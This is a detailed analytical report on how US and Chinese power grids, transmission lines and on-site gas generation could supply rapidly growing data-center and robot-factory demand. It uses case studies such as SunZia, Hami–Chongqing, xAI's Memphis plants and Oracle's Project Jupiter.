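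Dominion's queue had grown to about 70 GW of requests by February 2026, nearly three times the utility's record peak demand (JoJack 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). About 25 GW of that had projected connection dates before the end of 2031, or about 4 GW a year. New requests were arriving at 2 to 3 GW a month, six to nine times that rate. Manufacturing plants go through the same connection process.

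Google estimates that Dominion would need about 233 more substations to connect all 70 GW, or one for every 300 MW. Many of the requests are probably speculative, so Dominion should need far fewer. Virginia's governor has asked state regulators to make Dominion study large loads in groups, following the logic of Order 2023.

Connecting a factory doesn't ensure that the region can generate enough power for it. PJM, whose territory includes Dominion's, expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. Each year it holds an auction in which power plant owners promise to make capacity available in a future year. The auction for 2028–29 fell 6.8 GW short of what PJM wanted for reliability, and only 525 MW of the capacity it bought was new, even though the price reached its cap for the third auction in a row.

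#### Faster service for customers who can switch off

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider reforms for loads above 20 MW. FERC sought comments on whether operators could finish studies within 60 days for customers willing to cut their use, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of their grid upgrades.

In June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional operators it regulates to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones, instead of writing one national rule. The law firm Willkie expects this approach to limit litigation (*FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). All six operators replied in August.

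Several operators offer, or are preparing to offer, connections that customers can use before grid upgrades are complete. SPP can supply large loads for up to seven years if it may interrupt their supply. ERCOT's new rules let customers connect early if ERCOT can reduce their demand when nearby lines are full. FERC has ordered PJM to offer an interim service to users that share a site with a power plant. Customers can also install their own generators, which in Texas reduces the grid capacity they need.

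### How much more load could existing grids take?

Grid companies build for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) estimates how much new demand that spare capacity could serve if the new users switched off during the busiest hours.

They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area they set a ceiling at the highest summer and winter demand the grid had already served. They then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that it would cut back whenever the total exceeded the ceiling:

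curtailment rate = energy the new load gives up in a year ÷ energy it would otherwise use

Suppose a grid can supply at most 100 GW, and existing demand stays below 90 GW except for 100 hours a year, when it is 96 GW. A new 10 GW load would have to drop to 4 GW during those hours. It would give up 600 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.7 percent of the 87,600 it would use by running at full power all year.

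The Duke researchers found room for 76 GW of new load at a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent, 98 GW at 0.5 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent. At 0.5 percent, the new load would be cut back in about 177 hours a year, for about two hours at a time on average. In most of those hours, at least half of it could keep running.

On the middle estimate, the 98 GW would supply nearly nine million robots and their factories, enough for about three doublings from one million robots. Data center developers also want this capacity, however, and any they use would be unavailable for robots and their factories.

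The estimate probably overstates how much of the 98 GW is usable. It assumes that power can reach any point in each area, though it could not reach the empty data centers in Santa Clara. It also assumes that a grid can serve its record demand at any hour of the season. But owners shut plants for maintenance in spring and autumn, and solar panels that help meet peak demand on a summer afternoon produce nothing that night. The researchers left out these constraints and presented the result as a first estimate.

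Even if the average is 177 hours, a customer could lose power for days during a week-long cold spell in a bad year. Existing plants would also run more, so fuel use and electricity prices would probably rise.

### Could factories and robots be that flexible?

An operator could easily postpone charging during a two-hour cut and keep most of its robots working by charging them beforehand, but this would save little power because the robots' bodies use so little of the total. The batteries couldn't run the factories through the cut either, since a million fully charged robots like the Figure 03 would store 2.3 gigawatt-hours, enough to power their factories' equipment for 14 minutes.

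Most of the flexibility would therefore have to come from the machines. Assembly lines and machine tools can usually stop for two hours without damage. An electric arc furnace melts steel in batches, often in about an hour, so its operator can delay the next batch. An aluminium smelter can reduce its power briefly, but the metal in its cells freezes if the power stays off for many hours. Chip plants are less flexible because even a brief interruption can ruin the wafers being processed.

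A company with all of these could start with the loads that are easiest to cut. That would often be enough, because most events need only a partial reduction. At the 0.5 percent rate, there would be about 85 events a year. If the whole factory took an extra hour to restart after each one, it would lose about 1.5 percent of its output in total, or five to six days' worth a year. If accepting that loss let the owner start production two years earlier, the factory would gain far more output than it lost, provided the local lines could carry the power.

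## Building new transmission lines

Customers that can switch off at busy times can use the spare capacity of existing lines, but an economy that kept doubling its electricity use would soon need new lines. In the United States, a long high-voltage line often takes more than ten years to complete, though construction typically takes only two or three of those years.

### The steps before and during construction

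The times in this table are rough, and several of the steps can overlap.

| Step | What it involves | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Forecasting demand, choosing the end points and voltage | 1–3 years |
| Cost allocation | Deciding which customers pay | Months within one utility, years across several states |
| Route and land rights | Surveying the route, negotiating with landowners | 2–4 years |
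| Permits | Environmental reviews, federal, state and local approvals | 2–10 years |
| Equipment | Making towers, conductors, transformers and converters | 1–5 years |
| Construction | Foundations, towers, wires, substations and testing | 2–3 years |

Permitting is usually the longest stage of building a transmission line. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) puts the average at six and a half years, with some lines taking more than ten.

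Disputes over cost allocation can stop a line that is clearly worth building. Suppose a $3 billion line would save customers $4 billion in the state where it ends and $1 billion in the state where it starts, but nothing in the state between them. Regulators in the middle state have little reason to accept either the towers or a share of the bill.

A developer can save time by ordering equipment during the permit stage, at the risk of never getting permission to install it. However, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that a one-year delay can raise the cost of a large line by as much as 37 percent, as reported in *1-year delay for large US grid projects can increase costs* (Hale, 2025).

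### SunZia

The SunZia line carries wind power 550 miles (885 km) from central New Mexico to south-central Arizona. Its developers began licensing in 2006, according to Electrical Contractor's *Breaking Transmission Line News*, and federal permitting started in 2009.

SunZia's route passed near White Sands Missile Range. In 2011 the Defense Department accepted the route on condition that part of it move north, and the government picked the line as one of seven for accelerated permitting. A year later the department withdrew its support, fearing interference with missile tests. In 2014 it agreed to a compromise that would bury five miles of the line, according to a timeline from Senator Martin Heinrich's office (*U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*). The federal government approved the line in January 2015.

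That approval covered only federal land. The Interior Department noted that SunZia still needed state and local permits and the consent of other landowners. New Mexico's utility regulator then dismissed SunZia's application because it gave too little detail about the route. In 2020 the developer proposed a new route, farther from the missile range, which required a second federal review that ended in May 2023.

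Construction began in September 2023. Engineers energised the line in 2025 and tested it into 2026, according to WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid. The Miami Herald's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026) reported that the line and its 3,650 MW wind farm were fully operational by June 2026. Construction and testing took 33 months out of about 20 years, so the project would have taken about 17 years even if both had been instant.

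### Hami to Chongqing

State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, built a 2,290 km ultra-high-voltage direct-current line from Hami, in the deserts of Xinjiang, to the city of Chongqing. For direct current, ultra-high voltage means 800 kilovolts or more.

Xinjiang and Chongqing first agreed to pursue a power link in 2010, according to Chongqing Daily (2025). The authorities turned the line down in 2012, partly because Chongqing's peak demand was below 12 GW, too low to absorb the power. *HVDC in China* (2013), a slide deck from the State Grid research institute C-EPRI, still listed the line as planned for 2015. Officials revived the idea in 2017, after demand had grown, and State Grid began a preliminary study in May 2020. Much of the discussion was about which mix of coal, wind, solar and batteries would match Chongqing's evening peak.

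The national planning agency approved the line on July 20, 2023. Work started in August, and power reached Chongqing on June 10, 2025, less than 23 months after approval. CCTV, the state broadcaster, called the construction time a Chinese record for lines longer than 2,000 km.

### Physical and institutional delays

State Grid's line from Longdong, in Gansu province, to Shandong is a fairer comparison with SunZia, because it is almost the same length and its construction began three months earlier.

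| | SunZia | Longdong–Shandong | Hami–Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 885 km | 915 km | 2,290 km |
| Rated capacity | 3 GW | 8 GW | 8 GW |
| Final approval | May 2023 | February 2023 | July 2023 |
| Construction began | September 2023 | June 2023 | August 2023 |
| Power first flowed | 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |

The Longdong–Shandong line took 23 months to build and started at full capacity, based on dates in Seetao's *China's first! The integrated external UHV project was put into operation* (2025) and China Daily's *Gansu-Shandong integrated energy transmission project starts operating* (2025). SunZia took at most 27 months to energise and at most 33 to become fully operational. China builds faster, especially given how much more power its lines carry, but building at that pace would have saved SunZia less than a year.

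Weather and earthmoving account for some of the construction time. At the Hami end, safety rules forbid installation work in strong winds, which blow for almost a quarter of the year, and snow starts in October. This leaves about seven working months a year, so the builders used prefabricated walls and cable trenches. The Chongqing end required moving almost 3 million cubic metres of earth, and crews working day and night moved most of it in four months.

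Crews can build many sections of a line at once, so a longer line does not have to take much longer. On a 108 km section of the Longdong line, they had poured 180 of 182 foundations and assembled 152 towers by June 2024, according to CRI's *±800 kV Longdong-Shandong UHVDC Project (Gansu Section) Fully Begins Overhead Line Construction* (2024). Testing the complete system is harder to divide. One phase of testing at Hami involved more than 200 tests, and some staff worked until two or three in the morning for 20 days.

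The longer delays were institutional in both countries, though their causes differed. SunZia's developers had to satisfy a series of authorities, any of which could make them redraw the route. In China, the central government can largely settle the route once it decides it wants a line, but that decision may take years. Sichuan and Chongqing's 1,000-kilovolt line took 13 years to go from initial planning in 2009 to approval in 2022, then 27 months to build, according to Guo and Cui (2024). The government had shelved an earlier proposal after 22 experts disagreed over whether to use alternating or direct current and nine of them objected.

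An industrial explosion would remove some of this hesitation. Chongqing's peak demand reached 29 GW in 2024, and if officials had known in 2012 that it would, they would have had much less reason to reject the line. Certainty about demand would help less with a project like SunZia, where the dispute was over the route.

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which cuts the time limit for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days (Inquisitr, 2026, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*). As introduced, the bill also required planning between regions and set up a federal framework for permits and cost allocation (Lala, 2026, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*). Representative Josh Harder thinks the cost-sharing rules are probably the most important part (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA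 gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). The limit on lawsuits would have done little for SunZia, which was delayed mostly before final approval. Stronger federal authority over routes might have helped more.

### How much the United States builds

American developers completed 888 miles of new line at 345 kilovolts or more in 2024, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), a group that campaigns for more transmission. They built nearly 4,000 miles in 2013, when Texas was finishing a set of lines to its western wind farms. The Texas programme took about five years from 2008, when state regulators chose the lines and spread the cost across the state's customers.

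Meeting future demand at the lowest cost would require building at least 5,000 miles of new transmission lines a year, according to pv magazine's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025). That figure assumes a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, which needs more long lines than one with gas plants near cities.

Utilities do far more work at lower voltages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) counts 85,000 circuit-miles of new, upgraded or rebuilt line at 69 kilovolts and above between 2016 and 2024. Only 4 percent of the new mileage was at 500 kilovolts or more. The country therefore has many experienced line crews, but they mostly build and repair local lines. Even if all 85,000 circuit-miles had been new, the grid would have grown by less than 2 percent a year.

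Larger programmes have won approval. The Department of Energy lists $33 billion for the first 765-kilovolt lines in Texas, $21.8 billion for a Midwestern programme that includes a 765-kilovolt backbone, and $7.7 billion in SPP's region. At approval, the first Texas lines were due around 2030 and most of the Midwestern ones between 2032 and 2034. In 2025 regulators in five states disputed the Midwestern programme's cost allocation, complaining to FERC that MISO had overstated the benefits.

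### Converters, cable and crews

Direct current suits very long lines because it loses less power and needs fewer conductors, but it requires a converter station at each end. The station at Hami contains more than 10,000 electronic switches called thyristors, which are timed to within microseconds. At the Chongqing end, the 14 transformers for the first stage weigh 272 tonnes each.

Outside China, Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova make most of the large converters. Converter transformers also compete with other large transformers for skilled winders and test bays. The lines planned in Texas and the Midwest use alternating current, which avoids converters but still needs 765-kilovolt transformers and their scarce bushings.

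Power Magazine reports lead times of several years for transmission cables. The worst shortages are of insulated high-voltage cable for underground and undersea routes. Factories insulate it in very long continuous lengths, and one flaw can cause a failure. Overhead lines use bare wire, which is much simpler to make, so a country expanding its industry quickly could mostly avoid this bottleneck by building overhead lines on land.

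The need for crews is harder to avoid. The Chongqing converter station had more than 2,000 people on site at its peak, and American line workers typically train for three or four years. Robots able to climb towers and join conductors could ease the shortage of workers. They could also work in places where people struggle, such as a desert stretch of the Hami line where crews spent more than a year with no phone signal.

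### Carrying more on existing routes

The current in a wire heats it, and a hot wire expands and sags towards the ground. On shorter lines, heat usually sets the limit:

current² × resistance + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air

Replacing a line's conductors, or reconductoring, raises the limit on how much power it can carry. Newer conductors have a carbon-fibre core instead of a steel one, so they sag less when hot and fit more aluminium into the same diameter. They can roughly double a line's capacity while keeping most of the existing towers. In southern Texas, the utility AEP replaced about 240 circuit-miles of 345-kilovolt conductor in around three years, finishing in 2015, while the lines stayed in service.

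Dynamic line rating uses sensors and weather data to set the maximum current for a line hour by hour. Utilities traditionally set it by assuming a hot day with little wind. Carrying 20 percent more current produces about 44 percent more heat in the line, which stronger wind can remove. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, fitted sensors to congested lines and began using them in daily operations in 2022. The sensors took about a year to install and cost under $1 million, while rebuilding the lines would have taken two to three years and cost roughly $50 million. The gain in capacity is smallest on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often highest.

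Power-flow controllers help when electricity divides unevenly between parallel lines. If two 500 MW lines share power in a ratio of two to one, the busier line reaches its limit when the other carries only 250 MW, for a total of 750 MW. Balancing the flows raises the total to 1,000 MW. In 2021 Britain's National Grid installed these controllers at three substations in northern England, freeing about 1.5 GW of capacity.

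These upgrades would suit the early part of an expansion because they take months or a few years and seldom need new land. They help less on very long lines, where voltage and stability usually limit the power before heat does. If electricity use doubled every year, even doubling the capacity of every line would keep up with only one year of growth.

### Placing factories beside power plants

The Hami line should deliver more than 36 TWh a year, an average of 4.1 GW. On the middle estimate of 11 kW per robot, that would supply about 370,000 robots and their factories. Supplying 100 million robots from similar distances would take about 270 such lines. China had built 45 ultra-high-voltage lines of all kinds by 2025, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. At the Hami line's price of 28.6 billion yuan, 270 lines would cost about $1.1 trillion. That is close to what American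 utilities expect to spend on their grids through 2030, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*, so the number of lines looks like a bigger obstacle than the cost.

Building factories beside the power plants would avoid most of these lines, but the factories would still need transformers, switchgear and some backup for when the plant stops. Instead of transmitting electricity over long distances, they would have to ship materials in and products out. The table shows roughly how much electricity three processes use per tonne of freight, counting the main raw material and the finished metal.

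| Process | Electricity per tonne of metal | Freight per tonne of metal | Electricity per tonne of freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 14,000 kWh | 3 tonnes | 4,700 kWh |
| Steel from ore, using hydrogen | 3,500 kWh | 2.5 tonnes | 1,400 kWh |
| Steel from scrap | 500 kWh | 2.1 tonnes | 240 kWh |

Aluminium smelting is the strongest candidate for moving to where power is available. A smelter drawing 1 GW all year would make about 630,000 tonnes of metal and create about 5,000 tonnes of freight a day, or roughly one long train every two days. Companies already ship refined ore to Iceland to use its hydroelectric and geothermal power. But smelting uses only about a twelfth of the world's industrial electricity, so moving smelters alone would relocate only a small share of industrial demand.

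AI data centers can move even more easily, since they need only a fibre connection to deliver their work. Those that control robots in real time have to stay fairly close to the robots, but those doing research can be almost anywhere.

Steelworks that use ore need a mine, a port or a heavy railway nearby, which limits them to places such as Western Australia, which have both ore and strong sunshine. Scrap-based mills do better near the cities that supply their scrap. Cement is too heavy and cheap to carry far, so its makers stay near limestone and their customers.

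Chip plants and robot factories make products that are easy to ship, but they depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Moving one to a desert would leave it waiting for parts and repairs. A company building a whole new supply chain could put the suppliers there too, and a robot workforce would not need housing, schools or hospitals. The site would still need water, roads and a railway before the first factory could open.

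## Gas power built on site

Some data-center developers now build gas-fired power plants beside their own buildings instead of waiting for a grid connection. Engineers call this power "behind the meter" because it is generated on the customer's side of the meter that records power from the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that customers had placed binding orders for 75 GW of equipment for such plants by September 2026. They expected only about 3 GW of US data-center capacity to be running on such power by the end of that year. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells data on this market.

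### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

These developers mostly avoid heavy-duty turbines, which take too long to arrive. Instead, they use aeroderivative turbines, which turn a generator with the core of a jet engine; reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a car's; and fuel cells, which don't burn the gas. In a fuel cell, oxygen ions pass through a hot ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide.

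Most figures in the table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report. The turbine and engine efficiencies are typical values.

| | Aeroderivative turbine | High-speed engine | Medium-speed engine | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | 30–60 MW | 0.5–4.5 MW | 5–20 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Lead time | 18–36 months | 15–24 months | 15–24 months | depends on one maker's backlog |
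| Installation | 2–4 weeks | weeks | up to 10 months | weeks |
| Efficiency | 35–40% | 40–45% | 45–48% | 49–57% |
| Cost per kW | $1,700–2,000 | $1,700–2,000 | $1,700–2,000 | $3,000–4,000 |
| Main makers | GE Vernova, Mitsubishi, Siemens Energy | Caterpillar, Jenbacher, Cummins | Wärtsilä, Bergen, Everllence | Bloom Energy |

Engines are probably the easiest of these to make in much larger numbers. They run at 600 to 700°C, so only a few parts, such as those in the turbochargers, need nickel or cobalt alloys. The rest can be made from cast iron, steel and aluminium. Engines also don't need the single-crystal blades that limit turbine production, and power utilities rarely compete to buy these engines.

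Engine makers are also expanding faster than turbine makers. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030, which is growth of 23 percent a year, twice the rate that turbine makers plan. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. The number of manufacturers with data-center orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 in 2025 to 22 a year later, according to SemiAnalysis.

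Truck-engine factories could add far more. Enchanted Rock, which has deals of 300 to 500 MW each with Anthropic and Meta, builds half-megawatt generators around an engine derived from a truck engine. The world makes roughly three million heavy trucks a year. Assuming 300 kW each, their engines total about 900 GW, more than ten times the annual output of the gas turbine industry. Most of these engines burn diesel and would wear out within a few years of continuous running, and each would need a generator. Even so, a government that needed power urgently could convert some of these factories, as governments did with car plants in the Second World War.

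Jet engines are a smaller reserve of generating capacity. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines into 50 MW generators. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, has sold 29 turbines of 42 MW each to the data-center developer Crusoe for $1.25 billion, with first deliveries due in 2027. Boom aims to make more than 4 GW of turbines a year by 2030, according to Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* (2026), but it had never sold a power-generation product before the Crusoe deal.

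### Bridge power and islanded supply

Bridge power is on-site generation that powers a site until it is connected to the grid. The generators can then serve as backup. An islanded plant supplies its site without a working grid connection, either for a few years or permanently. A site that only exports power is not islanded, because it is still connected to the grid and shares its stability.

An islanded plant needs spare machines because it has to come close to the reliability of the average US grid connection, which delivers power 99.93 percent of the time. A 200 MW site might install nine 30 MW turbines, which is 35 percent more capacity than it uses. Seven run, one is ready to start if another fails, and one can be out for maintenance. A 400 MW site that relied on one 400 MW turbine would have to buy a second, doubling its capacity, which is another reason developers prefer small units.

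Small units mean more maintenance, however. If 500 engines each run 8,000 hours a year and need a minor service every 2,000 hours, technicians have to do about 38 services a week.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI showed that the approach could work. In June 2024 it began bringing mobile gas generators to its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and it had the first group of chips running by early September. It rented 16 MW turbines and 34 truck-mounted engine systems, so it didn't have to wait for a factory to make them. The site later got grid power, so its generators could serve as backup.

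xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former power-station site that an affiliate bought in July 2025. Mississippi let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents had challenged the temporary exemption in federal court, and the case was still open in September.

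By mid-2026 xAI had 1,498 MW of turbines operating across the two sites, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study from the data firm Cleanview. That was three-quarters of the behind-the-meter capacity he found running at US data centers. xAI reached this capacity from nothing in two years, but later developers will find this hard to copy because the supply of rental generators is limited.

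### OpenAI in Shackelford County

In October 2025 Oracle announced a deal with VoltaGrid, a company that owns generators and sells the power, for 2.3 GW of gas generation at Oracle's Texas data centers. Most or all of it is for a campus in Shackelford County that will supply OpenAI with 1.4 GW of computing. The plant will use more than five hundred Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each and will have no grid connection at first. Thomas describes a slightly larger plan, with 620 engines and 2.58 GW.

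In mid-2026, five of the buildings were under construction, but Thomas could not yet see any generators in satellite images. By September 10, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating imminently. If it started that autumn, the first power came about a year after the announcement. Most of the 2.3 GW will probably follow in 2027.

### Oracle's Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico, which will also serve OpenAI, has gone much less smoothly. In November 2025 the developers applied to build two gas-turbine plants. The western plant alone was to have 54 turbines totalling about 1,680 MW. The developers promised to limit each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions to just under 250 US tons a year, the federal threshold for a much longer review. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons a year, but they proposed to cap it at 248.9.

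State officials thought they could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold, so the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. The state then received 7,155 public comments and decided to hold a hearing. On April 27, 2026, the developers withdrew the applications and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which they expected to emit about 37 tons a year.

Fuel cells still need an air permit. New Mexico's Supreme Court halted Project Jupiter's permit proceedings in August and refused on September 1 to let them partly resume (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). It let them resume on September 17 (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). A month later, Oracle announced another redesign to cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent (Oracle, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*).

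Construction of Project Jupiter's power plant had not started by mid-October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). In early November, when finished buildings had no power, the state and the developers both asked to postpone the permit hearing (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*). The regulator was originally due to decide by November 23. Oracle had meanwhile proposed connecting to the local utility, El Paso Electric, and on December 1 it was offering the county a new benefits agreement (Salas, 2026, *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement*).

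The plant also lacks gas. It depends on a new 17.8-mile pipeline (FERC, 2026) that was due to open on August 15, 2026. The state twice refused the route, and the opening slipped to February 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. The federal government approved 16 miles of the route across its own land after a 14-day environmental review, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM Approves Green Chile Gas Pipeline for New Mexico Data Center*.

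According to FERC (2026), the pipeline can carry 400,000 dekatherms a day and costs about $60 million. At full output, 2.45 GW of fuel cells would use roughly 380,000 dekatherms a day, so nearly all the plant's power depends on this pipeline. The pipeline costs less than 1 percent as much as the fuel cells, which would cost $7 billion or more.

Oracle said in August that the project remained on schedule (KANW 2026). Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. If they are right, the project will reach full power a little over two and a half years after the first permit application. That is a long time by AI companies' standards, but about half the wait for a new plant with a heavy-duty turbine.

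### From orders to operating plants

Thomas counts 59 US data centers that plan about 90 GW of their own generation, up from 46 sites and 56 GW in Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* of February 2026. His capacity total is higher than SemiAnalysis's 75 GW because it includes projects that have not ordered equipment.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
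| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Cleanview expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generators to be operating by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure of 3 GW is probably more optimistic, because it counts only the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and spare generators. Shackelford will have 2.3 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of computers. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing would need about 5 GW of generators, and the 75 GW on order would support about 46 GW of computing.

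Outsiders can't easily check the 75 GW figure. Cleanview, which also sells its data, could identify only about 27 GW of specific equipment in permits and at sites. Its count is a few months older, and customers often order equipment before they apply for permits, but these reasons may not explain the whole difference.

Much of the gap between orders and running plants reflects normal lead times. Customers placed about 20 GW of the orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone. An engine ordered then, with a lead time of 15 to 24 months, would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The order total is therefore poor evidence of how quickly developers can finish plants, but the gap does not mean that 70 GW of projects have failed.

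The results for 2027 will be better evidence. Thomas thinks operating capacity could reach 13 GW by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, but only 5 GW if many slip. In the low case, developers would add about 2 GW in 2027, probably no more than in 2026, despite having far more equipment on order. In the high case, they would add about 10 GW, and shortages of permits, gas and workers would look much less serious.

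Even if developers install all 75 GW on order, the effect on a robot economy would be small. With a quarter of the machines held in reserve, the rest would power about five million robots and their factories, using the middle estimate of 11 kW per robot.

### Why equipment on order may sit idle

An islanded power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer before they finance it. The customer wants a believable completion date, which the developer cannot give without paying deposits on equipment. The developer needs the lenders' money to pay those deposits. Rich companies such as xAI can avoid the problem by paying for the plant themselves. Others buy power from companies like VoltaGrid, which own and run the generators under long contracts.

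Some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site. They can sell their delivery slots to developers who need power within a year or two. In one such sale, the new buyer paid 16 percent more than the turbine's contract price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Resale moves turbines to projects that are ready for them, but it does not increase the total supply.

#### Air permits

Regulators judge a plant by what it could emit if it ran at full output all year:

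potential emissions = emission rate × maximum output × 8,760 hours

At 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 259 MW gas plant could emit 250 US tons a year, the threshold for a major federal review. The developer of a plant that size or larger has to model its effect on air quality, install the best available pollution controls and go through public comment. Federal law gives the regulator a year to decide after the application is complete. Around Dallas and Houston, which exceed the federal ozone limit, the threshold is 25 tons, which a plant of about 26 MW would reach at the same emission rate.

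Fuel cells can stay below these thresholds at much larger sizes. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, for a fee of $900. A permit this cheap provides almost no evidence that a project has a customer, money or gas.

The temporary exemption that xAI used may not last. A January 2026 federal rule confirmed that the exemption for portable engines does not cover turbines of this size, though Mississippi had relied on its own rule. Data Center Frontier reports that federal regulators want to stop mobile turbines from running for long periods without permits.

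#### Firm gas supply

Other customers may already have rights to the capacity of a pipeline near the site, so a power plant that must run all the time needs a firm contract for a daily quantity of gas at sufficient pressure. The developer of the Hubbard campus in Texas has a contract for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, but has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW, which would need about seven times as much gas.

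New pipelines can take longer to complete than the generators. A 13.2-mile line in Louisiana, which will serve a utility's new power plants, should take 19 months from its federal application in July 2026 to its opening. In Texas, a developer can build a private line with mainly state approval but cannot force landowners to sell, so it may have to reroute the line if one refuses.

#### Electrical equipment and skilled workers

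On-site plants avoid the interconnection queue, but they still need transformers and switchgear. The plants often use the same medium-voltage equipment as the adjacent data center, so a developer may have to divide a limited supply of parts between the two.

SemiAnalysis estimates that US data-center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Electricians do about 30 percent of the work on site, and engine plants need them too. Combined-cycle plants rely more on boilermakers, of whom the United States has only about 10,200. Fuel cells need none of the scarcest trades. Building electrical and mechanical modules in a factory can cut labour on site by about 63 percent and licensed electricians' hours by about 85 percent. These savings depend on repeating the same design, which is difficult when a developer takes whatever generators it can get. Meta's 200 MW plant in Ohio, for example,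 uses four models of turbine and engine.

### Keeping an isolated system stable

The spinning generators on a large grid store energy that slows any change in frequency, the number of times a second that the current alternates. An islanded plant has only its own generators to do this. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly:

hertz per second = 60 × (shortfall ÷ generating capacity) ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

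The inertia constant is how many seconds the stored energy could supply full output. With a constant of three seconds, an extra 200 MW of demand on a 1 GW plant lowers the frequency by 2 hertz a second. Generators commonly disconnect to prevent damage once the frequency has fallen 2 or 3 hertz, so the operator has little more than a second to respond. On a 500 GW grid, the same 200 MW would change the frequency 500 times more slowly.

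AI training makes this harder, because thousands of chips start and stop working at the same time. At the first Colossus site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. The finance chief of Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, said in July 2026 that its data-center clients install on average half as much battery power as gas power.

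Batteries and fuel cells may also supply too little current to trip a breaker during a short circuit. A breaker usually detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but the electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit it to about 1.2 to 2 times. One remedy is a synchronous condenser, a large spinning machine that supplies extra current and inertia without burning fuel. Fuel cells also require other equipment to handle sudden changes in load. Jupiter may need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored energy very quickly. The largest existing installation of supercapacitors with fuel cells has 58 MW.

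Most robot factories would probably be easier to supply than AI training. Thousands of separate motors seldom start at once, so changes in their demand largely cancel out. Arc furnaces are an exception because their demand can swing by tens of megawatts as the scrap melts. A power plant serving them would need batteries or a large reserve of spinning machines.

### Paying for speed

A data-center owner that rents out AI computers earns about $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Microsoft's contract with the cloud company Nebius fits this range, at $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt. Companies that sell access to their own AI models can earn far more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90 percent. Revenue at that rate would cover a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days, compared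 with more than five months at the rental rate, where much of the revenue has to pay for chips.

The extra fuel cost hardly matters to either kind of company. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, a turbine plant with an efficiency of 37 percent would burn about $320 million of gas a year per gigawatt, compared with $200 million for a combined-cycle plant at 60 percent.

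Many factories could also afford to pay more to get power sooner. American industry uses about 0.39 kWh of electricity per dollar of value added, so one gigawatt running all year supports about $22 billion of value added. At the world average of 0.75 kWh, it supports $12 billion. A one-gigawatt plant costing $5 billion would therefore cost an average American manufacturer less than three months of value added. Today a large part of value added goes to wages. The owner of a robot factory would pay for robots instead, and if they were cheap, would have more left to spend on power.

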